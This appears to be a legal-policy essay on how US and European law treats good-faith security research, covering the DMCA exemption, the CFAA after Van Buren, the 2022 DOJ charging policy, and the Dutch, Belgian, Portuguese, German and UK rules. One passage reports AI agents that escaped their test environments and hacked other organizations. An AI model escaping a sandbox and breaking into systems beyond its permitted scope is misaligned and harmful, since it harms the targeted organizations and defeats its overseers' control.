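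BSA replied that the word applied only to the purpose of the circumvention, and that researchers could discuss the results freely afterwards. Other opponents worried about the Office removing the word. Election system vendors imagined a researcher who had some genuine interest in the software but also wanted to help a foreign adversary interfere in an election.

The Acting Register kept the word "solely" but adopted BSA's reading of it, which gave researchers much of what they needed. She wrote that the test is the researcher's purpose "at the time of circumvention". Someone who already plans to publish or teach from the results still qualifies, because those activities normally follow from research. Later conduct matters as evidence of the earlier purpose. If a researcher demands money from the manufacturer the next morning, a court may conclude that the researcher had planned to do so from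 the start.

Researchers also feared that a court might read "primarily", in the condition on using the findings, as "only". The Acting Register found this implausible. She was equally unpersuaded that the condition would exclude a researcher who advised people to stop using a hopelessly insecure device.

The Acting Register was more sympathetic to a third concern, that researchers might lose the exemption because somebody else used their findings to infringe copyright. She explained that the clause covers only the researcher's own use and handling of the information. Whether a researcher has facilitated another person's infringement depends on the ordinary rules of secondary liability, under which a person can be responsible for encouraging others to infringe, for example. Rapid7 and several other companies had proposed excluding only researchers whose main purpose was to facilitate infringement.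 The Acting Register rejected this because it would have protected people for whom this was a secondary purpose.

The Office's answer on paid work was less direct. AdvaMed had claimed in 2015 that medical device researchers exploited public fear for personal profit, and the Auto Alliance warned in 2018 that removing the limits on purpose and use would extend the exemption to "commercial activities". A consultant could reasonably take these objections to mean that her fee was a forbidden second purpose. The Acting Register mentioned publication and teaching in her guidance on "solely", but not fees. However, she agreed with a Justice Department letter whose examples of bad faith included looking for flaws to exploit "for illicit financial gain". An ordinary consulting fee is not illicit. If a client pays a consultant to find flaws, finding them is still the purpose of the work, so the consultant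 should qualify for the exemption.

In 2018, NTIA recommended removing these limits on purpose and use. Halderman and others petitioned for changes again in 2021, but the rule adopted that year kept both words. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin have asked the Copyright Office to renew the exemption in the current round and keep both words.

### Publishing after 90 days of silence

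Suppose an engineer buys a router, gets past its encryption at home while it is offline, and finds a way around the login page. She reports the flaw to the manufacturer and gets no reply. After 90 days the manufacturer still has no fix, and she publishes an article with working exploit code.

Under section 1201(j), she has the owner's authorization because she is the owner. The first factor favors her because she shared the findings directly with the developer, and the manufacturer's silence does not change that. The second factor is a problem because anyone who downloads the code can use it to break into a stranger's router, so a court could find that she used her findings in a way that facilitates a breach of security. Neither factor includes a waiting period, although the 90 days would help show that she was careful. The statute does not specify how much weight each factor carries, so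 she could not be confident of the result.

Section 1201(g) would probably not help her, even if her work counted as encryption research. It requires a good-faith effort to get permission before the circumvention, and she didn't write to the manufacturer until afterwards. Her report would count in her favor only if she had met that requirement.

She does better under the current definition. She got past the lock to look for flaws, and a plan to publish would not change that purpose. She tested her own router offline, so the work was designed to avoid harm. The condition on harm covers how she carried out the research, so the risks of publication belong under the condition on using the findings.

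The question there is whether she used the information primarily to promote the security of the routers or their owners. She can say that the manufacturer had a chance to fix the flaw, that owners now know to replace the router, and that the code lets other engineers confirm the flaw and test defenses. The best argument against her is that the article alone would have warned owners without giving burglars a tool. "Primarily" allows some bad effects alongside a protective purpose, and she has a fairly strong case. It would be weaker if she had published the code on the day she found the flaw, and very weak if she had secretly sold it to the highest bidder.

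The temporary exemption's wording about wrongdoers also helps her, because it refers only to copyright infringement, while Section 1201(j) refers to breaches of privacy and security. Code that lets people into other people's routers does not necessarily help anyone infringe a copyright.

Even if she qualifies for the exemption for breaking the lock, she could still face a claim for publishing her code under the separate ban on trafficking. That ban covers technology that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. EFF argued in 2015 that vehicle security research fell into none of these categories. That argument is easier to make for her article than for a program whose main function is to get past a login.

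## When do US prosecutors decline to charge a researcher?

An engineer who tests her own router at home runs little risk under the CFAA. Her risk is greater if she tests the website where the manufacturer's customers manage their routers. Suppose she notices that the address of her account page ends in her customer number, changes one digit, and sees a stranger's page. She has found a serious flaw, but she has also read someone else's data on the manufacturer's computer without asking. Whether that is a federal crime depends on two phrases in the CFAA, and whether anyone would prosecute her for it depends largely on a policy the Justice Department adopted in May 2022.

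### Two ways to break the CFAA

The act's broadest offense targets outsiders who access a computer "without authorization", meaning they have no permission to use it at all. It also targets insiders whose use "exceeds authorized access", meaning they may use the computer but obtain information in it that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

Courts long disagreed about whether insiders exceed their authorized access when they look at information they are allowed to see, but for a forbidden reason. The US Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In an FBI sting, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database in exchange for about $5,000, supposedly to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted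 him of exceeding his authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision upholding his conviction, and much of the argument was about the word "so". The government argued that people are not entitled "so to obtain" information if they break any express limit on the circumstances of obtaining it, including a limit on purpose. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" refers only to the method mentioned earlier in the same sentence, using a computer the person may access. Under this test, which Barrett called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", an employee who can open Folder Y does not violate the act by opening it for a bad reason, but she does violate it by opening Folder X if that folder is off limits to her.

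Justice Barrett also pointed out that the 1984 version of the law had referred expressly to an insider's purposes, and that Congress later removed those words. She added that the government's reading would have made it a crime to read the news on a work computer against an employer's rules. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that whether someone is "entitled" to information naturally depends on the circumstances.

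After *Van Buren*, a bad purpose no longer turns permitted access into a crime, so researchers who break a website's terms of service face less legal risk. By the same reasoning, wanting to get a flaw fixed does not excuse the engineer under the statute, because the page she opened belongs to another customer and was off limits to her.

The Court did not settle what can close a gate. According to the technology policy blog Project DISCO, a footnote in the ruling left open whether contracts and policies can do so, as well as code. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* adds that it is uncertain whether a cease-and-desist letter, a demand to stop doing something, is enough. EFF (2022) criticized a ruling that lets the owners of sites that are not fully public, such as Facebook, invoke the CFAA against a user after notifying that user personally.

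### When the Department will bring charges

Federal prosecutors have to follow the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of the department's manual that deals with the CFAA. Barrett had criticized an earlier version because it told prosecutors only that charges for breaking a website's terms "may not be warranted". The 2022 text rules out charges based on such a breach alone. Its conditions for the two kinds of offense are:

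| Condition | "Without authorization" | "Exceeds authorized access" |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nobody with the authority to give permission had allowed the defendant to access the computer under any circumstances | The defendant could access some areas of the computer, had no right to access others under any conditions, and accessed one of those |
| Divisions within the computer | No condition | Code or configuration divides the computer into areas such as files, folders or user accounts; a contract, terms of service or employee policy is not enough |
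| Knowledge | The defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized | The same |
| Goals | Prosecution would serve the department's goals for the CFAA | The same |

The permission condition for outsiders is fairly generous. If one person with the authority to approve a test has done so, someone else's objection does not make the tester an outsider.

For insiders, the condition about code goes further than *Van Buren*, which left open whether contracts and policies can also limit authorized access. The department will not charge people merely for embellishing a dating profile or creating fictional accounts on a housing website, even if the site's terms forbid it. It also will not argue that users automatically lost their authorization by breaking a contract. This helps researchers, who often open extra accounts to see how a site behaves.

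A charge can still rest on a contract if the contract bars someone from particular files in all circumstances. It is not entirely clear how this fits with the condition about code. Probably code must divide the computer into areas, and a contract may then put one of those areas entirely off limits, even if no technical barrier stops the employee from opening it.

An owner can also revoke permission expressly, for instance in an unambiguous letter that the user receives and understands. From then on, the department treats the user as unauthorized. If the manufacturer told the engineer in writing to stay off its website, even logging in to her own account could count as unauthorized access.

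As an example of a chargeable case, the Justice Department's charging policy describes a person who may use only his own account on a web service but opens someone else's. The researcher did almost exactly that. She could have opened two accounts herself and tried to reach one from the other, which would have revealed the flaw just as well without exposing a stranger's data. Even if the site's terms allowed only one account per customer, breaking them would not by itself support a federal charge.

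### What the defendant has to know

Prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Proving that she later misused information she was allowed to obtain is not enough. The engineer did not know those facts if she mistyped her customer number and landed on a stranger's page, but she probably knew them if she then tried the next number.

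The department says prosecutors can prove knowledge through the owner's warnings to keep out, the defendant's own words or behavior, or technology meant to limit access, even if that technology failed. The engineer therefore cannot rely on the website having let her in. Her lawyer could argue that a site that never checks who is requesting a page has no gate, but separate accounts with separate passwords are probably enough to show that she knew the page was not hers.

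The knowledge rule has recently become important to AI companies too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the 2022 policy while at the department, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for such incidents under the current statute. No employee had told the agents to hack anyone, so it would be hard to prove that a person knowingly hacked the organizations.

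Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents might behave this way. That seems right as a matter of responsibility, but it stretches the department's rule, because knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is inside a particular computer without permission. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit touched on the issue in August 2026. *cfaa*, a collection of posts about the act by Masnick, Cushing and Gellis, reports that the court found that a person, rather than an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. It can still be hard to work out which person that is.

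### Good-faith research as a reason to decline

A prosecutor who can prove access and knowledge must still decide whether a case would serve the department's goals. The policy lists eight factors. Seven are things to weigh, such as how sensitive the computer was, whether the conduct threatened national security or public health, and how it affected the victim. The eighth is closer to an instruction that the prosecutor "should decline" if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be.

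Prosecutors reach this question only when they already expect to have enough evidence to convict. The engineer's lawyer can therefore concede that she broke the law and argue that her purpose, precautions and use of the findings were those of a researcher. Although *Van Buren* made an insider's purpose irrelevant to guilt, under the policy it is still a reason for leniency.

The policy directs prosecutors to the definition on page 258 of the Register of Copyrights' 2021 recommendation but words it differently. The Justice Department changed the U.S. Copyright Office's "computer program" to "computer" and added "online services", which suits research on websites. It also dropped the clause about facilitating copyright infringement.

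More importantly, the department left out the exemption's device and permission conditions. Access with the owner's permission is generally not a CFAA offense, so an instruction that protected only researchers with permission would protect almost nobody.

As a result, the charging policy can cover research that the copyright exemption does not. The engineer had no permission to test the manufacturer's website, so she probably falls outside the exemption, but she may still qualify for leniency under the policy. If she bypassed an access control to reach the stranger's page, she could avoid a hacking charge and still face a claim under section 1201.

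Who applies the definition also matters, because a researcher who qualifies for the exemption can rely on it in court, while the charging policy helps only if the prosecutor agrees that the researcher meets its definition. If the evidence of good faith is mixed, the policy does not require the prosecutor to decline, and the decision may depend on the other seven factors. The prosecutor might then be more lenient about a few stray pages from a router company's website than about a few stray records from a hospital.

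Some of the wording remains untested. In README's *How far can 'good-faith' hacking go?*, Harley Geiger, then Rapid7's policy director, pointed out that nobody had litigated the copyright definition, and he was unsure how far "correction" of a flaw could go. The article gives the example of Max Butler, a hacker whose 1998 worm broke into vulnerable servers and installed a fixed version of their software. The worm also gave Butler a backdoor, so he was plainly not acting "solely" to correct the flaw.

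The case would be harder without the backdoor. Andrew Crocker, an EFF attorney, took "correction" to mean research aimed at developing a patch. His reading is probably safer, because someone who changes the software on thousands of strangers' servers cannot know what else will stop working, and would struggle to show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass". The department's one example of bad faith, extortion, resolves only the obvious cases. Extortion clearly includes threatening to publish customers' data unless the manufacturer pays, but not politely asking whether it pays for reports. The policy gives no guidance on a researcher who describes a flaw in general terms and withholds the details until the manufacturer agrees on a fee.

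The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, shows how someone can use the language of research to cover up extortion. In 2016 two hackers copied data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Sullivan had the company pay them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, and the hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan hid the breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber over an earlier one at the time.

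Both hackers later pleaded guilty. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact. Under the charging policy, prosecutors likewise consider authorization "at the time of the defendant's conduct", so a later bounty payment cannot authorize an earlier break-in.

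### What prosecutors can find out

In the engineer's case, the manufacturer's logs may show whether she opened three customers' pages or 30,000, and notes on her laptop may show what precautions she planned. Investigators can interview her and the manufacturer's staff. By then they also know whether she reported the flaw, sold it or did nothing.

Hindsight can mislead them as well. After a test has brought down a website, even a sensible plan may look careless.

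The policy also recommends that prosecutors consult a computer crime coordinator in their district at each important stage of an investigation. They may act first when they need to save electronic evidence, because companies often delete it after a short time. Before bringing charges, they must consult the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section in Washington, which can compare the case with others around the country and advise on whether the work was good-faith research.

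If the section recommends in writing against charges, a prosecutor who still wants to bring them must generally first inform the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. If the charge is "exceeding authorized access", the prosecutor needs that office's approval. The policy has no matching procedure for a decision not to charge, so when the section objects to charges, dropping a case is administratively easier than bringing it.

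### Is a policy enough?

The department presented the policy as a description of its existing practice. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". According to SC Media's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and ‘good faith’ security research*, officials reviewed a decade of the department's cases and found only one in which it had used the CFAA against a researcher for security research.

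That figure is reassuring, but it comes from the prosecutors themselves and depends on whom they counted as a researcher. It also suggests that the policy would have changed very few outcomes. The policy's main benefit may be to encourage research that people would otherwise have avoided.

Law firms were cautiously positive. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) said the changes provided "some welcome clarity" for researchers and penetration testers. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, was warier in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022). He advised researchers to "be really careful" before relying on the policy, because the line around legitimate research was "still murky" and the company concerned could still sue.

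EFF called the policy a good start but had several complaints, the first about the word "solely". A hacker who reports a flaw to get it fixed may also want a fee or a talk at a security conference, and EFF feared that prosecutors might count these as additional purposes. The worry about payment has more force than the one about conference talks, which looks overstated because the Register repeated her office's more generous reading of "solely" in the same 2021 recommendation that the department cites. The Computer Crime section took part in that proceeding, so it knows about this reading, although the charging policy does not expressly adopt it.

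EFF also objected to the rule on revoked permission. It said that Facebook and LinkedIn had sent cease-and-desist letters to researchers and journalists whose access they disliked. It argued that a company should not be able to turn its critics into potential criminals by sending them a letter. It wanted a rule under which a person exceeds authorized access only if they defeat a technological restriction.

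This is a serious objection, because a company can easily send a letter. But the instruction to decline good-faith cases still applies, because permission is not part of the definition. The engineer could ignore the manufacturer's letter and still be a good-faith researcher. However, she would be relying entirely on the prosecutor's judgment, and ignoring the letter would make the rest of the case easier to prove.

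EFF's broader complaint was that an agency policy does not bind the courts and that a later administration could withdraw it. EFF wanted Congress to amend the CFAA. The policy itself states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so the engineer could not get a charge dismissed by showing that the prosecutor had ignored the manual.

Bailey told SC Media that the concern about a future administration was fair, but he urged researchers to "take the W". He also said it was surprisingly hard to write a law that protects legitimate research without creating a loophole for criminals, and invited researchers to help define good practice. Geiger also warned that it was "definitely not a given" that Congress would produce the same result.

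The policy has lasted longer than its critics feared. The online version of the Department of Justice's *9-48.000* lists its last update as May 2022. In October 2026, under a different administration from the one that adopted the policy, Johnson quoted its rule on knowledge as current.

It is much harder to tell whether the policy has ever kept a researcher from being prosecuted, because prosecutors do not usually announce the cases they decline. No court appears to have ruled on what the policy's definition of good-faith research means, so a researcher cannot look up earlier decisions to see how many strangers' pages she can open before her work falls outside it.

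### State charges and private lawsuits

The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State anti-hacking laws remain in force, and EFF considers some of them even broader than the CFAA. State prosecutors can also use ordinary criminal law, as they did against two penetration testers in Iowa.

In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test its buildings and networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms. Early on September 11, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack in a locked door. They set off an alarm, waited for the police and produced an authorization letter. The deputies made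 some calls and seemed satisfied, but the sheriff then arrived and arrested both men.

The sheriff thought the testers had broken the contract by forcing the door. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for a physical break-in. A more basic problem was that Coalfire, according to its chief executive, Tom McAndrew, had not understood that the state owned some things and the county owned others. GRL Law, which represented the testers, likewise said in *All Charges Dropped in Dallas County Courthouse Security Breach* that the argument centered on who had the authority to approve a test of a county building used by state courts.

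Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in January 2020. The sheriff still insisted that only he could authorize such a test. The men eventually received a $600,000 settlement, Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports.

The federal policy did not apply because the testers faced state charges for entering a building, but its conditions would have fit the case well. The testers had a signed contract and no apparent reason to doubt the state's authority to hire them, so it would have been hard to prove that they knew of any facts that made their entry unauthorized. They were jailed despite the contract. McAndrew said that Coalfire would normally treat a request from a client's security chief to test a list of network addresses as enough, and that the firm was now asking when it should have a lawyer check.

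Rapid7 (2021) judged that researchers faced private lawsuits claiming more than $5,000 in "loss" much more often than federal prosecution. It proposed a defense against such suits that would still have let victims sue over physical injury or threats to public safety. *Van Buren* narrowed "exceeds authorized access" for private plaintiffs too, but they do not have to follow the charging policy, so a company can sue the engineer even if her intentions were good.

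Even a threat to sue can put pressure on researchers. In the 2021 copyright proceeding, Halderman and his co-petitioners said that Voatz, a voting technology company, had threatened researchers who found critical flaws in its system, even though the researchers had tried to follow its disclosure policy. The Copyright Office found no record that Voatz later sued.

The city of Columbus, Ohio, did sue a security researcher, in August 2024. A ransomware gang had stolen data from the city in July and later published much of it online. The mayor told residents that the stolen files were encrypted or corrupted, and so of little use to the thieves. David Leroy Ross, a researcher who goes by Connor Goodwolf, downloaded some of the files and showed reporters that they contained readable personal information. The city sued him for damages under state law, and a judge temporarily barred him from downloading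 or sharing any more of the data. The two sides then agreed on an order that let him talk about the leak but not pass on the files, and the city later dropped the case.

The charging policy could not have helped Ross against a civil claim. The definition of good-faith research might not have covered him either, because it applies to people who access a computer to test, investigate or correct a flaw. Ross had not broken into any city computer and was examining data that criminals had already taken.

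## What conditions do European laws set?

US prosecutors judge good faith largely by what a researcher intended and how she planned the work. Several European countries have added conditions that are easier to check, such as reporting the flaw within a day or avoiding techniques on a banned list. Dutch prosecutors follow a published policy, while Belgium and Portugal protect researchers by statute. Germany and the United Kingdom have so far produced only proposals.

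### The Dutch prosecutors' three questions

Dutch law looks strict at first. According to NCSC-NL's *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*, guidance from the national cybersecurity center, nobody may look for flaws in other people's systems without the owner's permission. In principle, though, prosecutors open no criminal investigation when an ethical hacker finds a flaw and reports it to the organization concerned. Privacy-Web's *Wat is ethisch hacken*, which restates the prosecution service's policy as of May 2024, lists the three questions they ask to decide whether someone deserves this treatment:

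1. Did the person act in the context of a substantial public interest?
2. Was the action proportionate, meaning that it went no further than necessary to achieve the goal?
3. Was there a less intrusive way to achieve it? (Dutch lawyers call this test subsidiarity.)

The engineer who changed one digit in a web address and saw a stranger's account page can easily show a public interest, because the flaw exposes every customer. Opening one page was probably proportionate, though opening a hundred would not have been. She has more trouble with the third question, whether a less intrusive method was available, because she could have tested with two accounts of her own.

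Someone can start with a good cause and still be guilty of a crime. *Jurisprudentie en Praktijkvoorbeelden CVD* (2020), a collection of cases from the Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), describes a man who got into a hospital's systems several times. Exposing the weak security served a real public interest, but he admitted searching the medical records for a well-known Dutch person, which he did not need to do to prove the flaw. The court convicted him of computer trespass.

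Prosecutors have also used the same tests to clear someone. In December 2020 they announced that they would not charge Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher who had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account. They accepted that he had got into the account but concluded that he met the conditions for an ethical hacker.

The prosecution service concedes that proportionality and subsidiarity are the hardest factors to judge, for hackers as well as prosecutors. A hacker has to make several decisions quickly, often without knowing much about the system.

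The Dutch government's first disclosure guideline, from 2013, gave researchers more practical help. The guideline, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, treats installing a backdoor, guessing passwords by brute force and copying data as disproportionate. It suggests listing a system's files instead of copying them. The government also asked organizations to promise not to go to the police if a researcher follows their disclosure policy. That promise does not bind prosecutors, who can still bring a case on their own initiative.

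### Belgium's safe harbor

Since February 15, 2023, a change in Belgian law has protected researchers who meet certain conditions from criminal liability, even if the organization they tested never agreed to the testing (De Smedt, de France and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2025*, 2025). The protection covers companies as well as individuals, and DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) notes that it includes the target's own employees.

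Parliament carried these rules into a cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024, which took effect that October. The law implements NIS2, an EU directive that imposes security duties on important organizations, but researchers do not have to check whether a target is subject to those duties. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* explains that the protection applies either way. The main conditions, in article 23, are:

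- Intent. The researcher must not intend to defraud anyone or cause harm.
- Necessity. She must do no more than is needed and proportionate to confirm the flaw and report it.
- Reporting. Within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, she must send a short notice to the organization and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), the national authority. A full report must follow within 72 hours of the discovery.
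- Publication. She must not make the flaw public without the CCB's consent.

For a few sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services, she also needs a written agreement beforehand.

The deadlines make the Belgian rule much more demanding than the US definition, which contains no duty to report. An American prosecutor might treat a late report as weak evidence of bad faith, or ignore it, but in Belgium an honest researcher who reports late can lose her protection. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns that people who report flaws have no "general exclusion of liability" and must "scrupulously comply" with every condition.

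The publication rule would also count against the engineer who published her router flaw after the company had not replied for 90 days. In Belgium, she would need the CCB's agreement before publishing, even if the company never replied.

According to De Smedt and colleagues, the law covers hacking, IT sabotage and some telecommunications offenses. It does not cover breaking and entering, so it would not have helped testers like the two men arrested in the Iowa courthouse.

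The protection also covers only systems located in Belgium. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium points out that researchers may be subject to other countries' laws, which might not protect them. This is a problem for anyone testing websites, because an outsider often cannot tell before the test where a system is located. A shop in Antwerp, for example, may keep its customer accounts on a server in Ireland.

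### Portugal's list of banned techniques

Portugal followed with Decree-Law 125/2025, which amended its cybercrime law. The government published it on December 4, 2025, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* calls the result a "safe harbour" with strict rules, including immediate disclosure to the CNCS, the national cybersecurity center.

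The researcher's only aims must be to find flaws that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She must immediately report a flaw to the system's owner, the CNCS, and whoever is responsible for any personal data involved. She may not disrupt a service, or seek or receive economic benefit beyond her ordinary professional pay.

The decree-law also bars her from using certain techniques, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working), phishing and other ways of deceiving people, stealing passwords, installing malware, and deliberately altering or deleting data. She must keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

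Researchers can check the list before they start. For example, they may not send fake emails to a company's staff to see who gives away a password unless the company consents. They do not have to weigh the public interest against the intrusion, because the rule applies however useful the result would be. This restriction is a real loss, since many break-ins begin with such an email, but companies can hire testers for this work.

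The rule on pay is clear for a salaried consultant but less clear for someone who earns a living from bug bounties. She could argue that bounties are her ordinary pay, but she may not need to, because the decree-law separately exempts acts the owner has consented to. Even with consent, she must report what she finds to the CNCS.

If police question a researcher a year later, the rule on deletion may mean she no longer has the files that would show how little she took. A careful researcher would keep notes of what she did and when, without keeping anyone's data.

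### Tests of intent and tests of recorded acts

The table compares the rules in force. The last column separates conditions that depend on a person's intent from those that depend on acts that leave a record, such as a server log or a dated email.

| Condition | Netherlands | Belgium | Portugal | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Substantial public interest | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security | Mostly intent |
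| Prior permission | Required by law, but prosecutors may excuse its absence | Not needed, except for a few sensitive bodies | Not needed | Recorded act |
| Banned methods | No fixed list; the mildest workable method | No fixed list; only necessary and proportionate steps | Denial of service, phishing, password theft, malware and others | Recorded act, plus judgment where there is no list |
| Reporting deadline | No fixed number of hours | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full report | Immediately | Recorded act |
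| Data handling | No more access than the goal requires | No more access than confirming the flaw requires | Confidential; deleted within ten days of a fix | Recorded act, though deletion is hard to prove |
| Publication | By agreement with the organization | Only with the CCB's consent | Data obtained must stay confidential | Recorded act |
| Payment | No fixed rule | No fixed rule, but demanding money may show intent to defraud | Nothing beyond ordinary professional pay | Both: payments leave records, but "seeking" gain is a matter of intent |

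None of the three countries has dropped intent altogether, and doing so would be unwise. A criminal could sell a flaw and still report it to the authorities within an hour. The records would show no wrongdoing until someone discovered the sale.

The recorded conditions are good at excluding people. An investigator who finds malware on the server, or no report after a month, can exclude a researcher without working out what they were thinking. A list of banned methods may be useful to an AI provider for the same reason. The conditions are less good at showing that somebody is honest, and they can exclude honest people who make a mistake.

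Some of the records are also less definite than they look. Belgium's 24-hour deadline starts when the researcher discovers a potential flaw, and often only she knows when she began to suspect that a strange error message pointed to one. Logs can show when she connected to the system but not when that suspicion began.

### Germany's lapsed draft

Germany has no comparable protection. Section 202a of its criminal code punishes anyone who, without authorization, gets past a security measure to reach data not meant for them. KriPoZ (2024), which sets the current text beside the proposed one, gives the maximum penalty as three years in prison. Section 202c covers preparing for such acts, which worries researchers who write or share hacking tools.

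The wording might protect the engineer who changed a digit in a web address, if the site had no security measure to bypass. But a recent case suggests that this protection is unreliable. A programmer investigating a problem with software from the company Modern Solution found a database password stored in the program itself. He used it and saw that he could reach data on the customers of many online shops. The courts treated the password as a security measure, although anyone with the software could find it, and fined him.

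Germany's justice ministry published a draft reform on November 4, 2024. The ministry wanted a clear legal line between security research and conduct that deserves punishment, and heavier penalties for serious cases such as attacks on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). Under the draft, access would not count as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible for the system, to its manufacturer or to the federal cybersecurity office, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The draft set no deadline in hours and did not list banned techniques, so it was closer to the US approach than to the Belgian one.

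The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, warned that the draft left a "dangerous gray area", according to heise online's *CCC*. Part of the concern was section 202c, which the ministry deliberately left unchanged. The reasoning, according to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, is that preparing for access should be lawful if the access itself is lawful. That is probably correct, but a researcher has to infer the meaning of one section from an exception in another.

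Civil society groups had wanted parliament to pass an improved version of the draft before the February 2025 election, according to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. The governing coalition collapsed two days after the draft was published, and the draft lapsed. Industry has kept asking for a replacement, though companies disagree on what it should contain. The car parts supplier AUMOVIO wants intent to decide whether a test is criminal (*Hackerparagraph reformieren und Rechtssicherheit für Cybersecuritytests schaffen*, 2025). Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, asks for clear definitions and rules on how researchers pass on what they find (*Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts*, 2025).

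Claudia Plattner, who heads the federal cybersecurity office, has also called for change. She said in an interview that someone who reports a problem in your software should not face prosecution and that "we just have to say thank you" (heise online, *Hacker Paragraph*). But in August 2026, Germany's computer science society was still complaining that the law prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2026). It contrasted this with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges companies to report vulnerabilities.

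### Britain's promised defense

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and still has no defense for security research. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add one for researchers who comply with certain safeguards, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reports. In May 2026 the government announced that the change would come in a National Security Bill.

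The bill had not arrived by that summer, when the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* described it as "forthcoming". Parliament did pass the similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026), but the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) list the state threats bill separately from the one that is supposed to contain the reform.

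The safeguards in the UK's planned cybercrime law reform may leave researchers very little protection. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing sources briefed on the plans, that the defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council and do the testing themselves. Officials reportedly said about 300 people hold the accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the sector's workforce.

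The engineer would fail almost every condition, since she was not scanning and has no accreditation. It is also unclear what "personally" means when a researcher has an AI agent do the testing, as is now common. According to The Record's sources, the proposals do not address this.

### Do strict conditions deter researchers?

Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that tying the defense to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Much good research comes from students, hobbyists and bug bounty hunters. Critics objected just as strongly to requiring researchers to stop once they find a flaw, because companies routinely ask for proof before they act on a report, and a researcher who has to stop cannot provide any.

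The Belgian deadlines could discourage reporting for a different reason. An amateur who finds a flaw late on a Friday has until Saturday night to notify two organizations. If she reports it after that, she confesses to a crime without a secure defense, so she may decide to say nothing. The limit on publication also gives her less leverage over a company that ignores her.

Lawmakers who favor tight conditions mainly worry about giving criminals an excuse. Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* reports that when two peers proposed a legal defense in Britain, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, objected that criminals could exploit it. In a later debate, in March 2026, the House of Lords considered a defense for people whose actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing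 Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Fuller calling it a "hackers' charter". He complained that an intruder who happened to find something would go free, and feared that AI would let people automate such intrusions on a huge scale.

Fuller's objection applies to some extent to a rule that tests only for public interest, because a thief's lawyer can try to meet that test after the arrest. It applies much less to a rule like Belgium's. Few thieves will notify a government agency within a day of breaking in, so the deadline makes the excuse hard to invent later. The CCB has also tried to limit the burden on honest researchers by accepting a short first notice and acting as the default coordinator between them and the organization.

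That defense works better for the deadline than for the publication rule. Prompt reporting already distinguishes a researcher from a thief. Making her wait for official consent to publish may protect users while the company prepares a fix, but it does little for them if the company doesn't intend to produce one. The British requirement to stop at discovery is the hardest to justify, because the Belgian and Portuguese rules already forbid unnecessary intrusion while letting researchers confirm that a flaw is real.

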